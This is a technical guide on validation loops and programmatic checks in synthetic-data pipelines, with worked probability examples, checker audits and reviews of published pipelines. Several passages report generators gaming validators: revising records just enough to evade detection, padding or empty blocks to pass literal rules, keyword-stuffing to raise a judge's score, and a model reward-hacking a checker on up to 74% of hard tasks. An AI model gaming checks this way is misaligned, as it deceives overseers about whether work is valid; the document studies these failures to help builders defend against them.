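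The loop made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Using a majority vote of nine checks per round gave almost the same result, at 12.7% and 6.3%. When the model revised an answer only if all nine checks rejected it, the loop made 6.0% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of the initially wrong ones.

Most of the harm came from runs that ended without the model accepting an answer. Among initially correct answers, 77% of those that reached the round limit were wrong by the end, compared with 2.5% of those the model accepted before the limit. Samanta and colleagues therefore returned the first answer whenever a run reached the limit or the model rejected an answer but couldn't find an error in it. With this change, the loop fixed more answers than it broke.

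### The loop that stops at the first pass

Most pipelines leave accepted records alone and revise a rejected record until it passes. This protects valid records that pass the first check, but it gives the validator repeated chances to accept each invalid record by mistake.

With *v* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, as before, and with *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the validator immediately accepts 665 valid and 60 invalid records out of 1,000. It rejects the other 35 valid and 240 invalid records. Revision breaks about 4 of the valid ones and repairs 120 of the invalid ones, so about 152 of the 275 revised records are now valid. The validator accepts 144 of these, along with 25 invalid records, and sends the rest back.

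Two equations give the final result without following every round. Let *x* be the chance that a record which is invalid now will be invalid when it finally passes, and let *y* be the same chance for a record that is valid now. Then

*x* = *f* + (1 − *f*)[(1 − *a*)*x* + *ay*]

*y* = *r*[(1 − *d*)*y* + *dx*].

In the first equation, an invalid record either passes at once, with probability *f*, or goes to revision, which may not repair it. In the second, a valid record can become invalid only if the validator rejects it. Solving them gives *x* = 0.335 and *y* = 0.002. The share of invalid records in the dataset is *vx* + (1 − *v*)*y*, or 10.2%. If *a* is only 0.1, *x* rises to 0.715 and the share of invalid records to 21.7%.

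When *r* is small, *x* is close to *f*/(*f* + *a*(1 − *f*)). The outcome depends on whether the invalid record passes undetected before the generator repairs it. The damage rate has little effect because the validator rejects few valid records, but a validator with a high *r* exposes many more of them to damage.

The number of revisions the pipeline allows also matters. This table assumes that it discards any record still failing at the limit:

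| Revisions allowed | Admitted of 1,000, *a* = 0.5 | Invalid share | Admitted of 1,000, *a* = 0.1 | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 725 | 8.3% | 725 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 894 | 9.5% | 822 | 12.6% |
| 2 | 957 | 9.9% | 872 | 15.5% |
| 5 | 997 | 10.1% | 952 | 19.6% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 10.2% | 1,000 | 21.7% |

In both cases the yield rises to 100%, but the dataset gets worse because of the 275 records that pass only after revision. About 15% of these records are invalid when *a* is 0.5, and 57% when *a* is 0.1. Auditors should therefore check them first, as they should with records that passed on a late draw.

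### Revising compared with starting again

In the example, drawing new records fills the dataset and keeps the invalid share at 8.3%, which is better than revising at either repair rate. Revision does better only if a revised record is more likely to be valid than a new one. New records are valid 70% of the time, and *a* has to be about 0.67 for the revised batch to match that.

For a hard specification the comparison changes, because a fresh draw is valid only 10% of the time:

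| | Fresh draws until one passes | Revise until it passes, *a* = 0.5 | Revise until it passes, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, *v* = 0.3 | 8.3% invalid | 10.2% invalid | 21.7% invalid |
| Hard, *v* = 0.9 | 65% invalid | 30% invalid | 64% invalid |

With *a* = 0.5, revising the hard records more than halves the invalid share and lowers the average number of versions per record from 3.6 to 2.2. Revision does as well as fresh draws when *a* is only about 0.09. However, violations of a rule that the generator usually fails to meet may also be hard to repair, so *a* needs to be measured on the hard specification itself. A dataset in which 30% of the hard records are invalid is still bad, and more revision won't fix it while *f* stays at 0.2.

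Experiments that give repair and starting again the same budget also find that the better choice depends on the model and the task. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, the code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did six to seven points worse when they saw their own failed program and placebo feedback than when they started again. With 7 billion parameters, the best repair method and starting again were statistically indistinguishable, but repair by reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

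*AlgoVeri* (2026), which tests models on writing programs with machine-checked proofs, found that GPT-OSS-120B did no better with repair than with the same number of independent attempts. Gemini kept improving over repair rounds, but the study made this comparison only for GPT-OSS. In *DualityCert*, each method had eleven attempts. Independent attempts scored 10.3 points higher with DeepSeek-Chat, while a feedback-based strategy scored 14.7 points higher with Qwen-Plus.

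Revising a rejected record can preserve the parts that are already right, but seeing the failed draft may also lead the model to repeat its mistake. To find out which effect is larger, a builder can take 100 rejected records, have the model both revise each one and generate a replacement from scratch, and then have people label both sets.

### How revision finds the validator's blind spots

Revised records are probably harder to judge than first drafts, although the calculations above assume they are equally easy. The loop sends back every violation that the validator notices and keeps every violation that it misses. A revision can therefore end the loop without fixing the record, as long as it changes the record enough to pass the validator.

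Suppose the validator flags the shop's 78-word reply as possibly too short. The generator adds one word, and the validator, which only estimates the word count, now accepts the reply. Or the validator flags an order number that doesn't match the ticket, and the generator deletes the sentence in the reply that drew attention to the mismatch. In both cases the revision makes the violation harder to notice without removing it. This can happen even if no model is trying to deceive another, because the loop stops as soon as the validator misses the violation.

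*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised a prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The revised prompt wrapped every explanation in a standard introduction full of those keywords, and the scores rose although the explanations had not improved. That loop optimised one prompt over many rounds, which is much more likely to exploit a judge's preferences than a few revisions of a single record. But comments that reveal the validator's preferred wording can have the same effect in a data pipeline.

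Even a modest change in *f* matters. If *f* is 0.2 for first drafts but 0.4 for revised records, the invalid share in the example with *a* = 0.5 rises from 10.2% to 13.1%. This difference in *f* won't show up in a test set made of first drafts.

One protection is to judge revised records with a second validator whose comments the generator never receives, so the revisions can't adapt to its wording. The second validator still misses many of the same violations as the first, for the reasons given in the previous section, so a programmatic check is better for any rule that code can test.

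### Choosing a stopping rule

The simplest rule is to set a low limit on revisions, after which the pipeline discards the record and generates a new one. One or two revisions are a reasonable starting point because most of the benefit comes early. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, models achieved about half of the attainable gain within two of eight rounds, and in the benchmark of code instructions most gains also came in the first two. For the leading models in the study by Jiang and colleagues, a higher limit adds little computation because few records reach it.

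A pipeline can also stop when the generator starts repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues found that 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of rule, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. For word-count rules, runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to stop repeating itself, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. A new draft from the original specification is probably a better use of the next call.

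When rules are strict, a loop that ends when drafts stop changing has to compare them exactly. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) stopped a loop when successive drafts barely changed in meaning. On 60 questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than six fixed rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But if a reply must have at least 80 words, going from 78 to 80 makes the record valid while hardly changing the meaning, so this measure could end the loop one revision too soon.

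Another option is to keep the best version instead of the last one, but it is hard to know which version is best. In Shrivastava's test, keeping the first draft had the highest average score of any practical policy, at 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds, though that difference could be due to chance. Choosing the highest-scoring round for each question would have given 0.785, but no signal available during the loop could identify that round. Part of that gap is probably noise, since the highest of several unreliable scores tends to be too high. The test used an 8-billion-parameter model for both writing and judging, and the questions had short answers that left little to revise.

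Wu and colleagues offer a cautious form of this rule, VRR-Guard, which keeps the current version unless a revision wins at least five more of the validator's eight votes. They recommend it for validators that can barely tell valid records from invalid ones. With Llama 3 8B, whose *J* was 0.03, VRR-Stop reduced validity from 80.3% to 22.3% because its estimates of the validator's error rates were wrong, while VRR-Guard kept validity at 79.3%. But VRR-Guard's caution limits improvement when revision works. In the favourable setting, it reached 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five fixed rounds.

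Calibrated stopping, as in VRR-Stop, uses the measured rates most fully but needs more preparation. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 labelled pairs of records from before and after revision to estimate *a* and *d*. They estimated *f* and *r* from repeated votes without labels, the step that failed for Llama. A builder who already has a labelled test set can estimate *f* and *r* from that instead.

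Calibrated stopping also determines only whether to revise a record again, which is a different decision from whether to accept it at the gate. In the example with *a* = 0.5, a record that passes after its first revision has an 85% chance of being valid. That is above the break-even level of 83%, so another revision would be expected to lower it, and VRR-Stop would return the record. An assistant that must give an answer should do the same, but a dataset doesn't need any particular record. If the target is 5% invalid records, one with a 15% chance of being invalid should go to a further check or be replaced.

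## Choosing and writing programmatic checks

Programmatic checks avoid many of the problems described so far, but code applies a rule only as written, and people often write the rule slightly wrong. Builders therefore have to decide which rules to check with code, then test that code much as they would test a validator.

### Assigning each rule

For each rule, the builder can ask three questions in order:

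1. Can a program compute the verdict from the record and from reference data that the builder already has, such as a table of real orders?
2. If not, can the builder split the rule into a part that a program can compute and a part about meaning?
3. What does one false pass cost?

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* used a stricter form of the first question to choose rules for its benchmark. It kept a rule only if code could determine the verdict from the response and the rule's settings alone. "Maintain formal tone throughout" and "the response must be factually accurate" both failed this test. With reference data, code can check part of the accuracy rule. For example, it can compare a delivery date with the shop's order table, though it still can't judge whether an arbitrary claim is true.

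Many mixed rules can be split between a program and the validator. Suppose the shop requires each reply to state the delivery date correctly. A program can find the dates in the reply and compare them with the delivery field. The validator then only has to judge whether the sentence presents the matching date as the day the parcel arrived.

The more harm a false pass would do, the lower the residual violation rate for that rule has to be, and so the lower *f* has to be. If the validator's measured *f* is too high for a rule about meaning, the builder can either narrow the rule until code can check it or have a person read every accepted record.

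Here are the answers for the shop's seven rules. The costs are invented, and another shop might judge them differently.

| Rule | What a program can compute | What is left for the validator | Cost of one false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund" appears nowhere | Whether the reply contains the word | Whether the reply offers "your money back", if the shop wants to ban that too | High: the assistant may learn to promise refunds |
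| 80 to 120 words | The word count | Nothing | Low: one reply is a little short |
| All six fields are present | Which fields exist and whether any is empty | Nothing | Medium: the training software may fail on the record |
| Order number format | Whether the whole value fits the pattern | Nothing | Low: one order number looks odd |
| Identical order numbers | Whether the two values are equal | Nothing | High: the assistant may learn to answer about the wrong order |
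| Delivery follows purchase | Which date is later | Nothing | Medium: the assistant sees an impossible order |
| Polite tone | At most, whether the reply contains a listed insult | The verdict | Medium: one curt reply among thousands |

Programs should determine whether records pass the first six rules, including those where a false pass does little harm, because the code is short and cheaper to run than a model. The validator should check politeness, with an audit of the records it accepts. If even one rude reply were unacceptable, a person would have to read every accepted record.

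### Writing the checks

The word count, the pattern and the agreement between fields take only a few lines of pseudocode:

```text
n = number of pieces after splitting reply at whitespace
if n < 80 or n > 120:
    report "The reply has {n} words and needs 80 to 120."
```

if the whole of order_number does not match [A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{6}:
    report "The order number needs two capitals, a hyphen and six digits."

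if order_number is not equal to ticket_order_number:
    report "The order numbers differ: {order_number}, {ticket_order_number}."

if delivery_date is not later than purchase_date:
    report "Delivery on {delivery_date} does not follow purchase."
```

Each line settles something the written rule left open. Splitting at whitespace counts "free-of-charge" as one word, and it also counts a dash with spaces around it as a word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* puts its definition of a word in the prompt, so that the generator and the checker use the same one. The last check rejects same-day delivery, which the shop may not have intended.

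The pattern has to match the whole value. A program that only searches for the pattern would accept KT-4829137, because the first nine characters fit. Searching for the banned word "refund" anywhere in the text also rejects "prefunded", while searching for it as a separate word misses "refundable".

A check that compares fields needs a rule for which differences to ignore. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) ignores case, spaces and punctuation when it compares extracted values, so "TechCorp Inc." matches "TechCorp Inc". That is sensible for company names, but in the shop's data the same rule would treat KT-482913 and kt482913 as identical.

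The check can also stop matching the prompt. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes checkers that test something the instruction never required or reject a solution the instruction allows. Its remedy is to base both on a single source. The shop could store the limits 80 and 120 in one settings file and have its software insert them into the generator's prompt, the check and the failure message. If someone later raises the minimum to 90, all three change together.

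### Rules that generation can enforce

The pipeline can prevent some violations by filling certain fields with code instead of asking the model to write them. In the tool that Greco and colleagues describe, ordinary code can draw random values under conditions, such as requiring one value to exceed another. The shop could draw a purchase date and a later delivery date this way, generate one order number and copy it into both fields. The model would then write only the customer's message and the reply. Greco and colleagues point out that this also avoids the skew that can arise from generating freely and discarding failures.

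For the fields that a model does write, most providers can enforce an output format through constrained decoding. The builder supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and their types. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the provider converts the schema into a grammar and, each time the model generates a token (a short piece of text), blocks every token that would break the grammar. Anthropic's documentation for its version, *Structured outputs*, promises valid JSON, the right type in each field and no missing required fields.

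For the shop, this covers the rule about six fields but not most of the other rules. JSON Schema, the usual language for these descriptions, has no general way to require that two fields match or that one date follows another. It can limit a string's length in characters, but it has no word count.

Providers also enforce only part of what a schema can express. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, structured outputs don't support limits on numbers or string length. Most of Anthropic's software helpers remove such limits before sending the schema. The company dottxt, which sells its own structured-output tools, reports in a comparison last updated in February 2026 that Anthropic's helper then checks the response against the limits locally, while Gemini silently ignores unsupported properties. Both behaviours may have changed since, which a builder can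 check by requesting a few records under a limit that the model would normally exceed.

Large schemas cause further problems. *ExtractBench* found that enforcement sometimes lowered the share of valid outputs, and that no output was valid for a 369-field schema for company filings. The shop's schema is unlikely to have these problems because it has only six simple fields.

Output in a valid format can also contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON from written passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values were exactly right. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong when the answer was "American", and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. But some errors were fabrications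 that any schema check would pass, such as calling someone an "American country music artist" when the source never gave a nationality.

Enforcing the schema through constrained decoding doesn't fix this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. Constrained decoding is still worth using where it saves retries, but the pipeline has to check the values separately.

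### Where the checks go

A pipeline with both kinds of check can run them in this order:

1. The programs check each draft. If any check fails, the pipeline puts every failure message into the revision prompt and doesn't call the validator.
2. If the draft passes, the validator judges the rules about meaning.
3. After any revision, the new draft goes through both steps again.
4. Before the record enters the dataset, the programs check the exact text that the pipeline will store.

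Running the programs first saves model calls. The validator's prompt can then leave out the computable rules, so the validator won't report a wrong word count. The programs should report all failures instead of stopping at the first, because fixing one fault at a time takes more rounds and creates more chances to break something else. The messages should give the measured value as well as the rule, like the exact feedback that Jiang and colleagues tested.

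The third step repeats both kinds of check because fixing the word count may make the reply rude, and fixing the tone may make it too long. The record should enter the dataset only when the same version has passed both the programs and the validator.

The final check catches changes made after the revision loop. Greco and colleagues describe export steps that reshape accepted records into chat messages or other training formats. If one of these steps adds a standard six-word greeting, a 118-word reply becomes too long after it has passed every earlier check.

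How much a final check helps depends on how many of the remaining bad records break computable rules. The revision loop in the previous section left 102 bad records in every 1,000 (10.2%). If 70% of these, about 71, break at least one computable rule, a correct program removes all 71 and no valid records. That leaves about 31 bad records among 929, or 3.3%.

If the program misses one in ten of the violations it should catch, the rate is 4.0%. If only 30% of the bad records break computable rules, the rate is 7.4% even with a perfect program. The 3.3% consists entirely of records that break rules about meaning, so lowering it further requires a better validator, a better generator or human review.

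### How programs give wrong verdicts

The most detailed audit of rule checkers comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published in August 2026. It examined 30 programs that had reported 55,962 failures and found that 5,733 of those reports (10.2%) were wrong. (The match with the residual rate above is a coincidence.) This part of the audit covered only reported failures, so every error it found was a false rejection.

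These were the four largest causes:

| Cause | Wrong verdicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about the rule | 3,721 | The text avoids the letter "j", then a note announces that it avoids "j" |
| Formatting marks | 892 | A heading starts with "#", so the program reads "#" as the first letter |
| Code inside the text | 503 | The program counts full stops in code as the ends of sentences |
| Numbered lists | 379 | The full stop after "1." ends a sentence |

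In one example of the third problem, a response had five sentences and a block of code. The program counted eight sentences and rejected it. A customer-service dataset has few blocks of code, but the same kind of program would also count the period in "approx. three working days" as the end of a sentence.

It is debatable whether the verdicts caused by notes, the largest group, are wrong. If the rule bans the letter "j" from the whole response, a note containing "j" does break it. The rejection is also useful for a data pipeline, because such a note doesn't belong in the middle of a customer-service reply. Excluding these cases leaves 2,012 wrong verdicts, or 3.6% of the reported failures.

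The false-rejection rate differs from that percentage because its denominator is the number of texts that met the rule. The audit covered 82,628 checks, so at most 26,666 passed. The programs therefore rejected at least 17% of the texts that met the rule, or about 7% if the notes count as real violations.

The errors were concentrated in some of the 30 programs. Ten had none, including those that looked for banned or required words. The worst problems came from code that first had to find the sentences, the list items or the answer itself. In a later version of the benchmark, one program read everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one as a single JSON object, so it failed whenever a response contained several objects. It wrongly rejected 1,051 solutions to a logic puzzle. Fixing the bug would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on that puzzle from 15% to 59%, so anyone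 comparing generators by pass rate would have mistaken the program's errors for the model's.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers for its software tasks, including 24 that rejected correct work and 2 that accepted incorrect work. The researchers had initially attributed all but one of these problems to the model.

Other checkers are mostly too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of six benchmarks for AI agents and found both false passes and false failures, but more false passes. One program that scored lists of genes counted only the correct genes, so adding wrong ones did not lower the score.

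Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether a checker tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. Software tests more often accept wrong programs. This makes sense because a program that accepts only one form of answer will reject other valid forms, while one that checks only part of the work will miss faults in the rest.

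Some false passes come from a literal reading of the rule. One rule in the August audit required a certain number of code blocks. In 82.4% of the responses that passed, models had supplied empty blocks. The shop's generator could similarly end its 78-word reply with a second "Thank you for your patience." The reply would then have 83 words and pass. If the shop doesn't want padding, it needs another rule, such as a ban on repeated sentences.

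### Checks that a language model writes or runs

Language models can write these programs, and this is a reasonable way to start when the list of rules is fixed. The shop needs only a few short functions. A person can review them once, and the same code then checks every record.

The task of NSVIF, built by Su and colleagues, is harder because a model assigns the rules and writes new programs for each instruction, and no person reviews the result. All 23 of its false passes with GPT-4.1 occurred because the model changed the text when passing it to the checking program, instead of copying it exactly. The altered text satisfied the instruction, so the program accepted it, although the original broke a rule.

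The checker's result was correct for the text it received, so testing the checker alone would never have revealed the problem. A pipeline can avoid it by having ordinary code read the stored record and pass it to the checker. If a model has to call the checker, the software can compare the submitted text with the stored text and reject the call if they differ.

NSVIF also made 18 false rejections. Twelve were wrong judgments about topic or tone, and another four occurred when GPT-4.1 couldn't produce a working program. By default, NSVIF allows three attempts to fix the code and then has the model judge directly whether the rule was followed. This keeps the system running, but it replaces a computed verdict with a model's judgment. A data pipeline should record such cases as having no verdict and send them to a person.

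GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, identified all the rules in 734 of 820 instructions but misclassified at least one rule in 508 of them. It often treated the topic of a text as something code could check, and then wrote a program that looked for a word such as "education". With this model, NSVIF rejected about three-quarters of the valid texts and did worse than the plain judge. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and current models are much better at both tasks. But a person can assign seven rules to code or a model in a few minutes, so there is little reason to leave this to any model.

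A keyword is a poor test of meaning, even in a well-written program. A check for the word "education" can miss a text about schools and accept one about something else. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a benchmark with 24 kinds of instruction, the researchers fully compared 19 checkers with hand labels, and 18 matched the labels exactly. The other checker tested whether a text named at least two sources, which requires more interpretation than counting does, and it wrongly rejected three of 15 texts.

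Word lists can still help if only a match counts as evidence. A reply that contains a listed insult is almost certainly impolite, so the program can reject it. A reply without one should go to the validator, because phrases such as "as you should have noticed" can be impolite without containing a rude word. Lists also miss whatever nobody thought to include, just as a rule-based detector missed some of the sensitive data in *REDACT*.

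A revision loop makes word lists less reliable. If the failure message names the forbidden word, the generator can replace it with a synonym and keep the insult. Gupta and Joshi describe a stronger version of this problem in training. One checker was supposed to test whether models had worked out a logical rule, but it examined only the labels the rule should produce. One model learned to list the labels without finding the rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

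### Testing the checks

The first test is to run the checks on records that a person has confirmed as valid, including unusual ones such as a reply with a list, a web address or a hyphenated word. This test would have exposed a fault in IFEval, the benchmark of checkable rules. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that one IFEval prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the counting program accepted only the letters a to z.

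The second test uses records that each break one rule. The edits in the first section's table produce one such record for every rule, and the limits deserve extra cases. For the word count, replies of 79 and 121 words should fail, while replies of 80 and 120 should pass. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the checks caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. The program they missed rearranged a list it was supposed to leave alone, but the test list was already in order, so nothing changed. A check for matching order numbers has the same gap if the two numbers match in every test record.

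The same study traced each check to a sentence in the task description and flagged any check without a matching sentence. This finds requirements that exist only in the code. For example, if the shop's program rejects records with a seventh field, the written rules should ban extra fields.

Records that can't be valid are another useful test of the checks, because if one passes, the checks have a fault. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* included 444 prompts with contradictory rules, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". None of the responses from the 15 models tested passed all the checks.

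Malformed records need their own tests. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated 500 incorrect tool calls in JSON and added one check at a time:

| Checks in place | False passes, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool's name is also correct | 374 |
| The values are also correct | 187 |
| There are also no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
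| The output is one JSON object and nothing else | 0 |

Ray designed the incorrect calls to exploit these gaps, so the sizes of the steps depend on how many cases of each kind the test contained. The final zero doesn't mean that the checker is perfect. But the faults are realistic. Many JSON readers silently keep only one value when a field appears twice. If a record had two replies, the shop's program might check the second while the training software used the first.

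Ray also ran a standard schema checker on 80 incorrect calls. It accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of them as JSON. A test report should therefore count records that can't be parsed separately, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything will appear to work well.

As with a validator, the builder also needs to run the checks on real output from the generator and compare the verdicts with blind human labels. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* did this and found that one checker had treated the line that opens a code block as a short title. Its samples were small, at 15 to 31 texts per checker, and perfect agreement on 15 texts is still compatible with an error rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence. Records that only just fail a check are a good place to look for more checker errors.

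A language model can help by reading a checker's code and suggesting records that the checker would judge wrongly. *Veritas* uses a model this way, but counts a defect as confirmed only after the checker has given the wrong verdict on a counterexample. It also tested whether the auditing model could tell one checker written to be correct from one with a planted defect.

### Keeping track of versions

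A small change in a checker's settings can change many of its verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested mathematics checkers on rewritten answers, all equal to the reference answer. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the configuration. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

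If the shop raises its minimum from 80 words to 90, the label "passed" means something different before and after the change. Each record should therefore include the version of the checks it passed, with their settings and library versions. Greco and colleagues recommend storing validation thresholds, model versions and prompts with the dataset for the same reason.

After someone fixes a bug in a check, the pipeline can rerun the check on every stored record without calling a model. The rerun finds false passes to remove from the accepted records and, if the pipeline kept the rejected records, valid ones to recover. If the faulty check rejected a record before it reached the validator, the record still needs a verdict on the rules about meaning.

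## What data-generation pipelines have reported

Published pipelines differ most in which verdicts they leave to a language model. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* used only code to decide which cancer records to keep. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for every verdict. Most other pipelines combine code and a language model, including CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for preparing training data.

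| Source | What the pipeline makes | What code decides | What a language model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* | Lung-cancer records | Every verdict | Nothing |
| *REDACT* | Texts with labelled personal information | Where each label goes, and whether the dataset passes six final tests | How to repair flagged records |
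| *WinSyn* | Company emails with questions and answers | Whether the simulated project is consistent | Whether the answers have support |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Questions and answers about documents | Whether the fields are present and the right length | Whether an answer matches its source and is good enough |
| Li and colleagues | Pairs of answers, one of them flawed | Nothing | Every verdict |

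### Three programs and no model

The oncology study set out to measure what each check contributes. Three models wrote lung-cancer records in JSON: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and ClinicalCamel 70B, which had extra training on clinical text. Each record faced up to three tests:

- The schema test requires eight groups of fields, none of them empty.
- The vocabulary test requires at least one term that an outside service can match to SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts.
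- The staging test looks at the codes for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M), which together determine the cancer's stage. Distant spread, coded M1, always means stage IV. The test enforces that rule and also rejects a record whose stage is blank when all three codes are present.

The researchers added the tests one at a time, in separate runs of 512 records. In the run without a gate, 29.9% of the records failed the schema test and 20.1% failed the staging test, and all of the failing records entered the dataset. In the run with all three tests, the schema test rejected 148 records, the vocabulary test rejected another 24, and the staging test rejected none.

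That zero depends on the order of the tests. The study's pass rates imply that 117 records in the last run had faulty staging, but all of them had already failed the schema test. If the staging test had run first, it would have rejected those 117 records and left 31 for the schema test to reject. Some overlap is unavoidable because a blank stage fails both tests. A fairer measure of a test is how many records it alone rejects, which is 31 for the schema test, 24 for the vocabulary test and 0 for the staging test. The researchers still recommend keeping the staging test because another generator might fill in every field but with contradictory values.

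All the schema and staging failures came from ClinicalCamel, and only 44 of its 192 records passed the gate. GPT-4o had a perfect score on 128 records, but another 64 of its calls returned nothing, and the study left these out of its totals. Comparisons of generators by yield should include such calls, because they take time and may cost money.

The researchers also tried adding medical abstracts to the prompt. Llama's pass rate rose from 87.5% to 100%, while ClinicalCamel's fell from 22.9% to 13.8%. Of ClinicalCamel's 160 outputs, 75 contained no recognised medical term. The researchers credit the abstracts with Llama's improvement. But without abstracts, Llama had passed the vocabulary test on all 576 of its records in the three runs with fewer tests. The 24 failures behind its 87.5% pass rate may therefore come from a difference in how the researchers applied the test.

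The three tests also miss the error that the researchers use to show why checking matters, in which a note describes cancer in the lymph nodes of the chest but has the code N0, which means that no nodes are affected. The staging test would accept this record because it compares codes only with each other. Checking a code against a written description requires judging meaning, and this pipeline had no language-model validator to do that. The study therefore provides no evidence about how often a model would pass a bad record.

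### Labels that code can compute

Each record in *REDACT* is a text with a list of the personal information in it, such as names, account numbers and religious beliefs. Scoring a detector requires knowing exactly where each item starts and ends. Language models often get these positions wrong, so the first of the 16 hard rules forbids the generator to give them. The second requires it to copy each item into the list exactly as it appears in the text. A program then searches the text for each item and computes its position. This search also tests the copying rule, because the program can't find an item that the generator has altered.

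GPT-4o-mini repaired records that the pipeline flagged. After filtering, repair and the removal of 44 near-duplicates, 13,427 records remained, or 94.0% of the original number. Programs then tested the whole dataset against six release gates. Two of these allow no errors, requiring every position to be correct and every label to belong to one of 51 permitted types. Others are looser than the rules they enforce, so a dataset can pass even if some of its records break a strict rule. For example, the generator must list every occurrence of a repeated item, but the matching gate requires only 95% completeness.

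The dataset failed one check. The rules require the generator to also list the given name and family name separately whenever a full name appears. This worked for simple names but less well for compound surnames and names that include a patronymic, a part derived from the father's name. The researchers released the dataset anyway and disclosed the fault.

This failure allows an almost direct comparison between a model's check and a program's. The prompt required the generator to check its output against most of the rules, including the one about names, before returning it, but the program still found too many violations. A validator separate from the generator might have caught more of them.

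*REDACT* also provides evidence about what code can't do. The researchers tested five detectors on 1,000 of the finished records. One detector, Microsoft's Presidio, combines pattern matching with a small language-processing model. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as mentions of religion or health, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found only 2% of items that appeared in partial form, such as an initial and a surname. The language models may have had an advantage because a language model wrote the texts and may have expressed the sensitive facts unusually clearly.

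Other pipelines rely on Presidio, which was not one of this pipeline's own checks. CuratorKIT uses it to replace personal details with invented ones. By default, this step looks for names, contact details, and numbers such as those of bank cards, so a record that reveals someone's religion or illness can pass through unchanged.

### Answers that a model checks

*WinSyn* builds a simulated workplace from a short document. It invents a company with 20 to 25 employees, plans a project, writes a daily diary for each task and turns the diaries into emails. It also writes questions and reference answers, which researchers use to test systems that search company data. The four published datasets contain 601 emails and 100 questions.

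The earlier loop, in which a model critiques and a program decides what passes, suits the project plan because code can test much of it. Each task lists the files it will produce and the tasks that depend on them. A program checks that everything a task needs is produced by an earlier task. Other checks look for circular dependencies and timelines that don't fit the calendar. The researchers found these loops essential because even the best models kept making small mistakes, such as describing an event before it had happened.

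Code checks the plan, but a language model checks the reference answers, which determine other systems' scores. The model decides whether the diaries support each claim in an answer. For the longer answers, the pipeline rejects a draft with unsupported claims, adds the model's objections to the prompt and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The loop stops at the first draft that passes, which carries the risks described earlier.

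The pipeline reduces this risk by giving the generator only the diary entries relevant to a question. It also sets the answers before writing any emails and instructs the email writer not to contradict them. But the validator compares answers with the diaries, while the systems under test receive only the emails. A fact could appear in a diary and the reference answer but not in any email. A model later traces each sentence of an answer to a diary entry and then to an email, so this step also depends on a model's judgment.

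Such a gap would be hard to notice from the results. GPT-5.4 graded two search systems against the reference answers, and their average completeness scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. If a reference answer contains a fact that no email mentions, a system loses marks for leaving it out, and the loss looks like a failure to search thoroughly. A person could test for this by trying to answer a sample of the questions using only the emails.

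### A model's verdict from start to finish

Li and colleagues required each flawed answer in their dataset to break between one and five chosen rules and obey all the others. They prompted Gemini-3-Pro to make the error plausible and to hide it in the middle of a dense paragraph, where a skimming reader would miss it. GPT-4.1 then checked that each answer broke the chosen rules and obeyed the rest.

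Writing intentionally flawed answers was harder than writing good ones. The flawed answers took an average of 3.1 rounds, versus 2.3 for the good ones, and about 8% failed all five rounds, versus under 3% of the good ones. When a flawed answer failed, the generator had usually broken an extra rule by accident. In other cases, the intended violation was too subtle for GPT-4.1 to detect.

The pipeline discarded the violations that GPT-4.1 missed and kept only those it caught. Measuring GPT-4.1's false-pass rate on the remaining violations would therefore give a figure close to zero. The same problem arises whenever a builder uses a validator to create the test set for that same validator.

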